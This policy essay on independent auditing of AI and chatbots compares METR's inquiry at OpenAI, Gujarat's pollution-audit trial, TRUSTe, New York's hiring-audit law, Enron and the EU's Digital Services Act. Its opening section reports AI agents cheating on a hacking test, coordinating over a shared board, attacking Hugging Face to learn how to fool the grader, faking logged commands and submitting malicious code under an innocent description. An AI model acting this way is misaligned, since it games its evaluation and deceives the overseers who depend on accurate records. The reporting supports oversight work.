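METR's inquiry shows how much outsiders can learn in a short time, and how much the company's terms can restrict them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes both. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits in July and August. They had agreed on seven questions with the company:

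1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. A regulator would probably want answers to all four.

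The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning, and a copy of a message board the agents had created. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search the company's systems themselves or run the prototype, which OpenAI had deactivated.

The agents had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each had to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string of text. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be beaten that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

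In July OpenAI had said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR concluded that they did it mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to generate the secret strings, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer didn't actually read the transcripts, so they could simply have submitted the strings.

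The inquiry also shows why an auditor should check whether a company's data is complete. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, the company invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates, selected by a simpler and broader search. The investigators then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. An auditor of a chatbot could similarly check whether the conversations that parents complained about appear in the operator's records.

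Even complete records can be wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had successfully faked commands, so the record showed one command while the computer ran another. All the fakes METR found were small experiments, but it couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too long for three people to read. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR took no payment. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, drew attention to the credits and to the link between the analysing model and the attackers. GPT-5.6 Sol itself accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents.

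METR found no lies in the model's analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed any. It did find the analysis too charitable. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A rival developer's model might have been more neutral, but using one would probably have meant sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. An open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that, but might have made more mistakes if it was less capable.

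OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100, so readers have to rely on paraphrases for some of the evidence. METR also disclosed that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

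The inquiry doesn't fit neatly into one assurance level. With the private reasoning and the interviews, METR could examine this incident much more closely than a typical level 1 audit would allow. But OpenAI chose the dates and supplied the data, and METR had to take its word on some points, such as whether anything important happened in a ten-day gap in the records. A single grade would hide these differences in access, so an audit report should state what access the auditor had for each conclusion. Platformer noted that OpenAI didn't have to publish this much detail.

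### Evaluators who work inside the company

Six days is a short time to understand a company. In the autumn, two developers began to admit evaluators for longer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic wrote that it wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does.

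OpenAI agreed to let a team of six from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. The team will look for such attempts in training, in tests and in OpenAI's internal use of its models, and will examine whether anyone could detect them from the models' reasoning. Apollo is allowed to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. This permission matters because without it, readers might mistake a narrow study for a broad one.

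Apollo's access to OpenAI has a defined scope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and three other assessors, but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. An employee can follow an unexpected clue into another team's files, while an evaluator with a fixed scope may have to ask the people being examined for permission.

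Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising evaluations around specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. This would make it easier to decide what access they need. If a developer claims that its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, the evaluators need a full list of those uses, not just examples the developer picked.

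Governor Newsom has asked a group of experts whether California should require embedded evaluators at the most advanced AI developers and set standards for an adequate audit. Their recommendations were due in November, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). More than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators.

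### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reasons to limit access. A developer's training methods are valuable to competitors, and a thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without any safeguards. Each auditor with access is one more person a spy could bribe or a hacker could target.

To protect confidential information, Brundage and colleagues borrow several methods from other industries. Companies planning a merger use "clean rooms", isolated places or computer systems where a few approved people can study confidential files. An AI auditor could likewise work on the company's premises, on monitored devices, under a contract with penalties for leaks. This works well for documents, but auditors will still remember what they read, which is a problem if they audit a competitor next. The company could split the audit so that nobody sees too much, but then auditors are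 more likely to miss a danger that arises from combining two systems.

Auditors need protection too, since a company that sees their test questions can train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it's hard to trust an evaluator's independence or results without this protection. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, may partly solve this by running the auditor's tests on the company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but by January 2026 the trials had covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

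Redacting the published report protects secrets, but readers can't judge how important the missing parts are. METR handled this sensibly by stating at the top of its report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. A regulator may still need the full version. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on New York's frontier AI law, argues that confidentiality agreements shouldn't be able to keep findings from regulators.

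### Children's private conversations

A child's account of abuse at home needs a different kind of protection than a trade secret does. The company can agree to disclose its own secrets to an auditor, but the child probably never imagined that a stranger would read the chat. Asking families for permission would help but would distort the sample, because a teenager hiding a crisis from her parents is unlikely to want them to know the chats exist.

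Auditors can reduce the intrusion by having software do most of the reading. The operator would run the auditor's scoring program on its own servers and release only totals. Even a total can expose someone, for example if it shows that one 12-year-old in a small town discussed suicide. A standard protection, differential privacy, adds random noise to each total before release. Suppose the auditor counts children who received a harmful reply, so each child changes the count by at most one. If the noise is large enough that no child's presence can change the probability of any published result by more than a factor of 1.65, the typical error is about three children. An error of that size hardly affects a count of 400 but makes a count of 4 almost meaningless, so the method works poorly for the rarest failures, which are often the most serious.

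Even with scoring software, people would still have to read some conversations, because checking the program closely could mean labelling about 750 of them. Clinicians could label simulated conversations for part of this check, but the program may make different mistakes with real children. As a reasonable compromise, clinicians could read a few hundred real conversations, under the safeguards that Adam's Law allows, and the auditor could report the remaining uncertainty.

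### California's attempt to "trust but verify"

Even with these safeguards, somebody has to have the right to look. California's frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, mostly relies on disclosure. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explain the reasoning. AI companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies get powers to verify what they claim. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

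Over a year after the law passed, verification still needs work. Singer and colleagues conclude that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also identify decisions that will shape the system for years, such as how much detail a company's safety framework must contain. That decision largely determines how much access an auditor needs. An auditor can't determine whether a company kept a vague promise, even with full access. If a framework names the tests, the maximum acceptable score and the person who can stop a release, a few records and interviews may be enough.

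Legislators had planned for SB 53 to require independent audits from 2030, but removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without strong third-party verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

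Incident reports can't fully replace an audit. California law requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, and violators can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. But a company can report only the incidents it notices, and Anthropic's first search for intrusions by its models missed one of the four intrusions.

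## Can an auditor paid by the company be trusted?

An auditor that gets all the access it asks for can still write a misleading report, and it may gain by doing so if the company chose it and pays its fees. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 million to an auditor in future fees, and a critical report has a 50% chance of ending the relationship. A critical report then costs the auditor $750,000 on average. A false pass, a finding that the company meets the standard when it doesn't, costs the auditor money only if somebody finds out. If the chance of discovery is 2% and the damage to the auditor would be $10 million, the expected cost is $200,000.

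A 10% chance of discovery would raise that cost to $1 million and make honesty cheaper. Taking away the operator's power to choose its auditor would also make honesty cheaper, because the auditor would no longer lose fees by writing a critical report.

Outsiders are unlikely to discover that an auditor has favored the company, because few of them can compare the report with the facts. A parent who reads a summary of a clean audit can't tell how hard the auditor looked for problems. The auditor can also favor the company without lying, by using easy test scenarios, counting borderline replies as passes, or accepting a narrow scope.

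Credit ratings offer some evidence that being paid by a company can influence an auditor's judgment. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

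### The Gujarat trial

The best causal evidence comes from the experiment by Duflo and colleagues in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution, and reports to the state regulator.

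The system already had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about $480 on average for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly $800, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

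The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
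- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter received about $700 per audit and the most accurate half about $1,050.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. Auditors had also put 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading attracts less attention than one that looks too good. The colleges found only 19% in that range.

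Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings under the old system were false passes. The new system cut that by 80%, to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better firms alone don't explain the improvement.

Plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system's group, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or power to about 10% of the plants.

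The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Without random assignment, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. If the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, auditors would be tempted to skip it. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

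Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, while repeat checks found 14% there. The trial is still strong evidence against relying on licensing and rotation alone, because Gujarat already had both when 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

### What carries over to AI

A company that can choose its auditor has an incentive to look for a lenient one, whether the audit covers soot emissions or an AI system's conversations about suicide.

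The repeat checks are harder to copy for AI, which has no equally settled measurement. Gujarat's auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and procedures to measure the same pollutants at the same places. If one AI auditor finds failures in 20 of 2,000 test conversations and another finds 60, the gap is far too large to be chance, but the second auditor may have written harder scenarios, or the operator may have updated the model between the audits.

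For a fair comparison, the first auditor would have to save its scenarios, scoring rules and transcripts, and the operator would have to keep the tested version available. A second team could then rerun a sample of the scenarios and score some of the original transcripts without seeing the first team's scores. Records are easier to recheck than behaviour. If an auditor reported that a manager had approved every update, another auditor could pick 30 updates and look for the approvals. Adam's Law mostly concerns controls of this kind, so much of the auditing under it could be rechecked without agreement on how to measure emotional harm.

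But a 20% rate might be too low for chatbot audits. An auditor who falsified 20 readings in Gujarat had a 99% chance that a college would recheck at least one of them. If a chatbot auditor has only three clients and each audit has a 20% chance of being rechecked, there is a 51% chance that none will be. Adam's Law initially requires audits only of operators with at least $500 million in revenue, so repeating part of every audit would make more sense.

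Random assignment also works better with many auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Frontier AI has only a few evaluators able to examine the most advanced models, and some of them already work with a competitor of the company being audited.

The fall in pollution may be the Gujarat result least likely to carry over to AI. Gujarat's plants sent their reports to a regulator that could shut them down, whereas under Adam's Law the attorney general gets only a summary unless there is cause to demand more. Even an honest auditor might therefore have less effect on an operator than Gujarat's auditors had on the plants.

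### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe, founded in the 1990s, sold privacy certification to websites, which displayed its seal to reassure visitors. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, checked websites against independent data on bad conduct, such as sending spam or installing unwanted software. About 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

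Adverse selection is a more likely explanation for this than the seal making sites worse. A dubious site needs a badge more than a well-known one does, and a lenient certifier lets it in. Sites with a privacy seal from BBBOnLine, a stricter programme, were slightly more trustworthy than average. So paid certification can be informative if the certifier turns away enough applicants.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later alleged a more basic failure. It said in 2014 that TRUSTe had told the public it rechecked certified companies every year, but had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case, less than $200 for each missed check. A penalty that small would do little to change the calculation at the start of this section.

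The TRUSTe case suggests a risk in California's voluntary scheme under SB 813. If one of the state-approved verifiers (IVOs) is lenient, companies with a lot to hide might be the most eager to hire it.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, requires employers to get a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and to publish a summary. The audit compares how often a tool selects or favours applicants of different sexes and races. The law sets no minimum score, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

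For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and each employer decides whether its own tool fits that description. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law, decided that it didn't apply, or had no such tool. The researchers called this "null compliance".

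Official enforcement did little to clear this up. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a review by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city's consumer protection agency had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. The agency had received only two complaints in about two years, and the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

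Employers that do commission an audit also have considerable freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can also leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if the report discloses the choice. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, reported problems with the law's metrics and the reliability of the data. They run and work for an audit firm that sells software for complying with the law, so they have some interest in more demanding rules, but they also have daily experience of the current ones.

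New York's main problem was that employers could decide they didn't need an auditor, rather than that auditors were lenient. Adam's Law has a similar weakness, because each operator in effect decides whether an update needs an extra audit. Someone outside the company should check a sample of the updates that went ahead without one.

### Enron and the repair of financial auditing

In 2000, Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work for it. Late in 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by more than half a billion dollars, and it went bankrupt within weeks. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* attributes the audit failure to the bias that such a commercial relationship creates. The fees don't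 prove that, but Andersen stood to lose about twice its audit fee if it offended Enron.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bans auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. A committee of independent directors, not the executives, must hire the auditor, and the lead audit partner must change every five years. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. Fees from listed companies and brokers provide most of the board's funding.

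But the client still pays the auditor and can replace it. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

The reform that created the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, allowed expert inspectors to examine audits. They found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. These percentages overstate the general problem because inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, and a weak audit doesn't mean that the accounts are wrong. Still, twenty years after the reform, well-established firms with detailed standards were often signing opinions without enough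 evidence. The first auditors of chatbots are unlikely to do better without inspection.

There is also some evidence that inspection improves audits. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors who could be inspected with those who couldn't. Auditors who could be inspected gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The study wasn't a randomised trial, but its results fit those from Gujarat.

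### Payment in access, jobs and grants

Some evaluators of frontier AI take no money from the companies they examine, but a company can still reward them in other ways, such as by inviting them back. METR's inquiry at OpenAI showed that even an unpaid evaluator may worry about future invitations. This pressure is strongest on evaluators that would have no other work if a company shut them out. Someone at Redwood Research wrote in a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing official relationships with AI developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten the organisation's existence.

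The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a standard for independence called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has large gaps. Its checklist covers whether staff work for the company or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they left recently, consulted for it, or are discussing a job there. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

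Bak-Coleman found examples of each gap. One member of a team assessing Anthropic in November was in talks with the company about a job, although "No" was still a truthful answer to the checklist question. A former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on a report evaluating OpenAI. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its safety document for GPT-4o later co-wrote an evaluation of that model.

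None of this shows that a conflict changed a finding, and METR itself disclosed the job talks. Strict bans would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, because they learned about them at a frontier developer. A four-year disclosure rule would impose little burden. A ban on job talks during an evaluation, which California's AB 1405 imposes on registered auditors, seems reasonable even in a small field.

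Conflicts of interest can also make an evaluator too harsh. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which OpenAI named in November as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. An evaluator partly owned by a competitor might have a reason to exaggerate the problems it finds at OpenAI, or readers might suspect that it did.

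Charitable funding avoids dependence on the company under review but brings other ties. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a network of evaluators with overlapping boards and shared funders, many of them linked to effective altruism, a movement that puts great weight on catastrophic risks from AI. Such funders might prefer studies of models escaping human control to studies of how chatbots affect lonely teenagers. Using a mix of funders would help more than searching for one with no views. Without that mix, small assessors may come to depend on the companies they assess, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes.

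### Could reputation, liability and competition do the job?

Supporters of private verification argue that bad auditors will lose business. Shana Mansbach of Fathom, the nonprofit behind SB 813, made this case at a February panel recorded in dig.watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). In her view, companies will want verification because it clarifies their legal liability, makes them easier to insure and wins customers, and competing independent verification organizations (IVOs) would then keep improving their tests. She compared this system to UL, the laboratory whose mark appears on electrical goods.

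Whether an auditor paid by the company can be trusted depends on who is choosing the auditor. A school superintendent who buys only chatbots with a trustworthy mark gives auditors a reason to be strict. An insurer that will have to pay for an injury has an even stronger reason to prefer an accurate report. But an operator that needs any valid audit by January 2029 may prefer a cheap and friendly auditor, and auditors who want its business will compete to be both. Gujarat's audit market worked this way, with prices below the cost of an honest audit. Similarly, websites bought the TRUSTe seal that was meant for the public.

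Concern for its reputation didn't stop Arthur Andersen from failing its clients, although the firm was famous and lost nearly everything when its conduct came out. A partner's career may depend more on keeping one large client this year than on the firm's reputation over twenty years.

Liability can help if it covers undeserved passes. Under Adam's Law, families can't sue over a careless audit. If an operator can sue its auditor over a damaging report but nobody can sue over a flattering one, the threat of a lawsuit will make auditors more lenient. Legislators could protect auditors who report honestly and make auditors liable to injured users when they sign a report without supporting evidence.

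Public inspectors don't have to please a client, but they can fail too. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because it believed that government inspections weren't working. In a separate experiment there, the same researchers doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that these plants' compliance rose only slightly, partly because the extra inspections were assigned at random and found fewer extreme violators than inspections the regulator targeted itself. An agency can also become too close to an industry whose cooperation it needs, or lose staff to companies that pay several times as much.

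A government body can acquire the skills, though. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*, told the February panel that Britain's AI Security Institute tries to break the safeguards of major new models. It could do so within minutes at the start of 2025, but needed seven to ten hours a year later. Private auditors are also short of expertise. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from the British government's technology department (DSIT), lists quality, skills and access to information among the private market's main problems.

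### Who should choose, pay and check the auditor?

The Gujarat results support taking the choice of auditor away from the company. California could do this with the registry that AB 1405 creates. An operator would pay a fee into a state fund, and the state would draw a qualified auditor at random. The operator could object to an auditor that works for a competitor, but could not keep rejecting auditors until it got one it liked. This would need a new law, because current law lets the company choose.

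| | Gujarat trial | AB 1405 registry | SB 813 IVOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | Researchers, at random | The company | The company |
| Who pays? | A central fund, at a flat rate | The company | The company, at market rates that can't depend on the result |
| How does anyone check the auditor's work? | Unannounced repeats of 20% of readings | The agency can investigate complaints | The IVO reports yearly on its methods and funding |
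| What can a bad auditor lose? | Part of its fee, and possibly its certification | Its place on the registry | Its state designation |

Complaints are a poor substitute for repeat checks. The operator's and auditor's staff are best placed to notice a false pass, but both may lose by reporting it. A regulator that waits for the public to complain may hear very little, as in New York, which received two complaints in two years.

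The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to the Gujarat design. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from industry and assign auditors to audits. Government would oversee the audit firms directly. The proposal relies on private auditors partly because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence of federal agencies. Its weakness is that the fees are voluntary. A company that dislikes its assigned auditors could leave, and a clearinghouse that depends on voluntary fees would have some reason to please the companies that pay them. A compulsory fee would avoid both problems.

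Rotating auditors deserves less weight than it usually gets. A new auditor may notice what the last one overlooked, but it has to learn a complicated system, and every change gives another firm access to confidential information. Changing auditors every four or six years, after two or three of the audits that Adam's Law requires, would be a reasonable compromise. A long relationship would also be less dangerous if the state assigned auditors, because the auditor would not depend on the operator's goodwill.

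A ban on consulting is easier to justify. AB 1405 forbids auditors from judging their own work, as an auditor would if it had designed the operator's crisis protocol. The rule should also cover other large contracts with the same operator, because consulting fees could have influenced Andersen even if it had never audited anything it designed. The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September has no such rule. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord calls for outside assessments without defining who is qualified or what independence requires. The accord does lack these definitions, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications.

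The other safeguards would work better if the state published, for each auditor, how many operators it passed, how many deficiencies it found, and how often repeat checks produced different results. Schools and insurers could use these figures to spot lenient auditors, and the figures would not reveal how to defeat a chatbot's protections.

Independence alone doesn't make an audit useful. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) lists eight factors it considers necessary for effective outside assessment. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring law as an example of a law whose scope is too narrow to change much.

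Those warnings apply unevenly to California's two schemes. An IVO's remit can be broader than any statute, but the client can choose what the IVO examines. Registered auditors under Adam's Law must check a fixed list of duties, so an operator can't pay them to ignore simulated romance. A false pass from an IVO could also do more harm than no audit, because the company can cite it in court.

CDT's chief technologist, Miranda Bogen, doubts that even good outside testing can change companies without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Her view is consistent with what happened in Gujarat, where honest reports reduced pollution because plant owners knew that the regulator could cut off their electricity.

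## What does verification cost, and does it slow development?

Verification can cost a company in four ways. The company pays the auditor, its staff spend time on the audit, it may release a product later, and it may withdraw a product or never build it. Pollsters who ask whether people would accept slower innovation in return for safety assume the last two costs, which are the hardest to measure.

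Even the fees are poorly documented. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2026) told state senators that companies audited under European law had spent "millions of dollars" on outside fees, plus "countless personnel hours". It named no company, cited no source, and didn't say whether the millions paid for one audit or many. It also gave no figure for delays or abandoned products. The Chamber's June letter on a parallel bill, AB 2023, mentions only "significant costs". A firmer figure comes from METR's six-day inquiry at OpenAI, which used about $400,000 of computing credits, not counting salaries.

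### Two years of audits under the Digital Services Act

The European law the Chamber had in mind is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the closest large-scale precedent for independent verification. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The first round of audits, in 2024, covered 19 services, and the second covered 23.

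Large accounting firms did most of the first DSA audits. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, lists eight social media platforms in that round. Ernst & Young audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X chose FTI Consulting, the only auditor on the list from outside the Big Four.

Auditors under the Digital Services Act can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one, according to Verfassungsblog's *Auditing Platforms under the Digital Services Act*. In the first year, every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second year, 19 of the 21 services with published reports received a negative opinion, but negative opinions on individual obligations fell from 11%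 to 6%. KPMG staff wrote the Compact article, and KPMG sells these audits, so it has some interest in describing this as progress. Platforms may have fixed real problems or just learned what auditors look for.

The auditors' omissions are more worrying. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok, because the European Commission was already investigating those matters. Neither auditor reached a conclusion on the duty to protect minors. Holznagel found nothing in the DSA that explicitly allows auditors to leave out provisions under investigation. FTI kept auditing X's risk assessments during a similar investigation and reported seeing no evidence that X had done them robustly.

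EY also agreed with Meta, Facebook's owner, that it would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. For instance, where the law required "timely" action, the audit report recorded Facebook's own definition, 72 hours. For YouTube, EY declined to give an opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about the platforms they audited. An auditor who declined to give an opinion on a companion chatbot's algorithms would leave out nearly everything a child experiences. Holznagel read most but not all of the first-round reports, and later rounds may be better. But these audits show that a company can pay a large, well-known firm for hundreds of pages and still not learn whether its product is safe for children.

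The Chamber complains of a "continuous loop of auditing", which is a fair description of the timetable. The first reports came out at the end of 2024 and the second set about a year later, and the third round covers 2025–26. Each audit covers a year of conduct, so the next period begins as soon as the last one ends. The work is also growing. Compact expects the third round to add researchers' access to data and a code of conduct on disinformation, and auditors may start using the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors as a benchmark.

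However, a platform can keep releasing features while the auditor examines the previous year, so even continuous auditing doesn't have to delay development. The DSA's yearly audits are therefore better evidence about fees and staff time than about whether verification slows innovation.

### The same fee for a small company and a large one

The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, objected that yearly risk assessments and independent audits would impose disproportionate costs on its members, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Simple arithmetic with invented numbers supports the objection. If an audit costs $1 million, a small operator with $5 million in yearly revenue and 100,000 users would spend 20% of its revenue on it, or $10 per user. A large operator with $5 billion in revenue and 100 million users would spend 0.02%,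 or one cent per user.

| When audits happen | Average cost per year | Small operator | Large operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two years | $0.5 million | 10% of revenue, $5 per user | 0.01% of revenue, half a cent per user |
| Every year | $1 million | 20% of revenue, $10 per user | 0.02% of revenue, 1 cent per user |
| At each of four major updates a year | $4 million | 80% of revenue, $40 per user | 0.08% of revenue, 4 cents per user |

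The large operator could easily afford any of these schedules, but the small one could hardly survive the last. A real audit of a small operator would probably cost less, because it has fewer staff, systems and records to examine. If an audit cost $100,000 every two years, the expense would fall to 1% of the small operator's revenue.

For now, Adam's Law avoids the problem by exempting operators with revenue below $500 million from audits. A $1 million audit every two years would cost a company just above that line 0.1% of its revenue. Smaller operators still have to assess risks before a launch or major update. From 2028 they must also test every two years whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. These duties take staff time, but a small company can do the work itself.

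The exemption ends in 2032, and the small operator in the example would then have to pay the 10% bill. Extending the exemption indefinitely would be a poor solution, because companion apps did worse than general assistants in outside tests. A fee that rises with revenue would be better. If the two operators in the example split the combined cost of their audits in proportion to revenue, the small one would pay about $2,000 and the large one nearly $2 million.

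Auditing several comparable chatbots together, which Adam's Law allows, also lowers the cost. Suppose an operator offers ten characters that run on the same model, with the same filters and crisis protocol. Ten separate audits would cost $10 million. In a joint audit, the auditor would examine the shared parts once for $1 million and might spend $50,000 testing each of the other nine characters, for a total of $1.45 million, or $145,000 per character.

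The saving depends on the characters being alike, and the law doesn't define "comparable". A homework tutor and a flirtatious vampire may share a model but behave very differently with a 14-year-old. An auditor could reasonably group chatbots that have the same model version, filters and memory settings, then test each character briefly and split off any that behave differently.

### Are there enough auditors?

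CalChamber (2026) argued in its June letter that AI auditing is too young for broad, recurring audits. It cited a limited pool of qualified auditors and a lack of widely accepted auditing standards.

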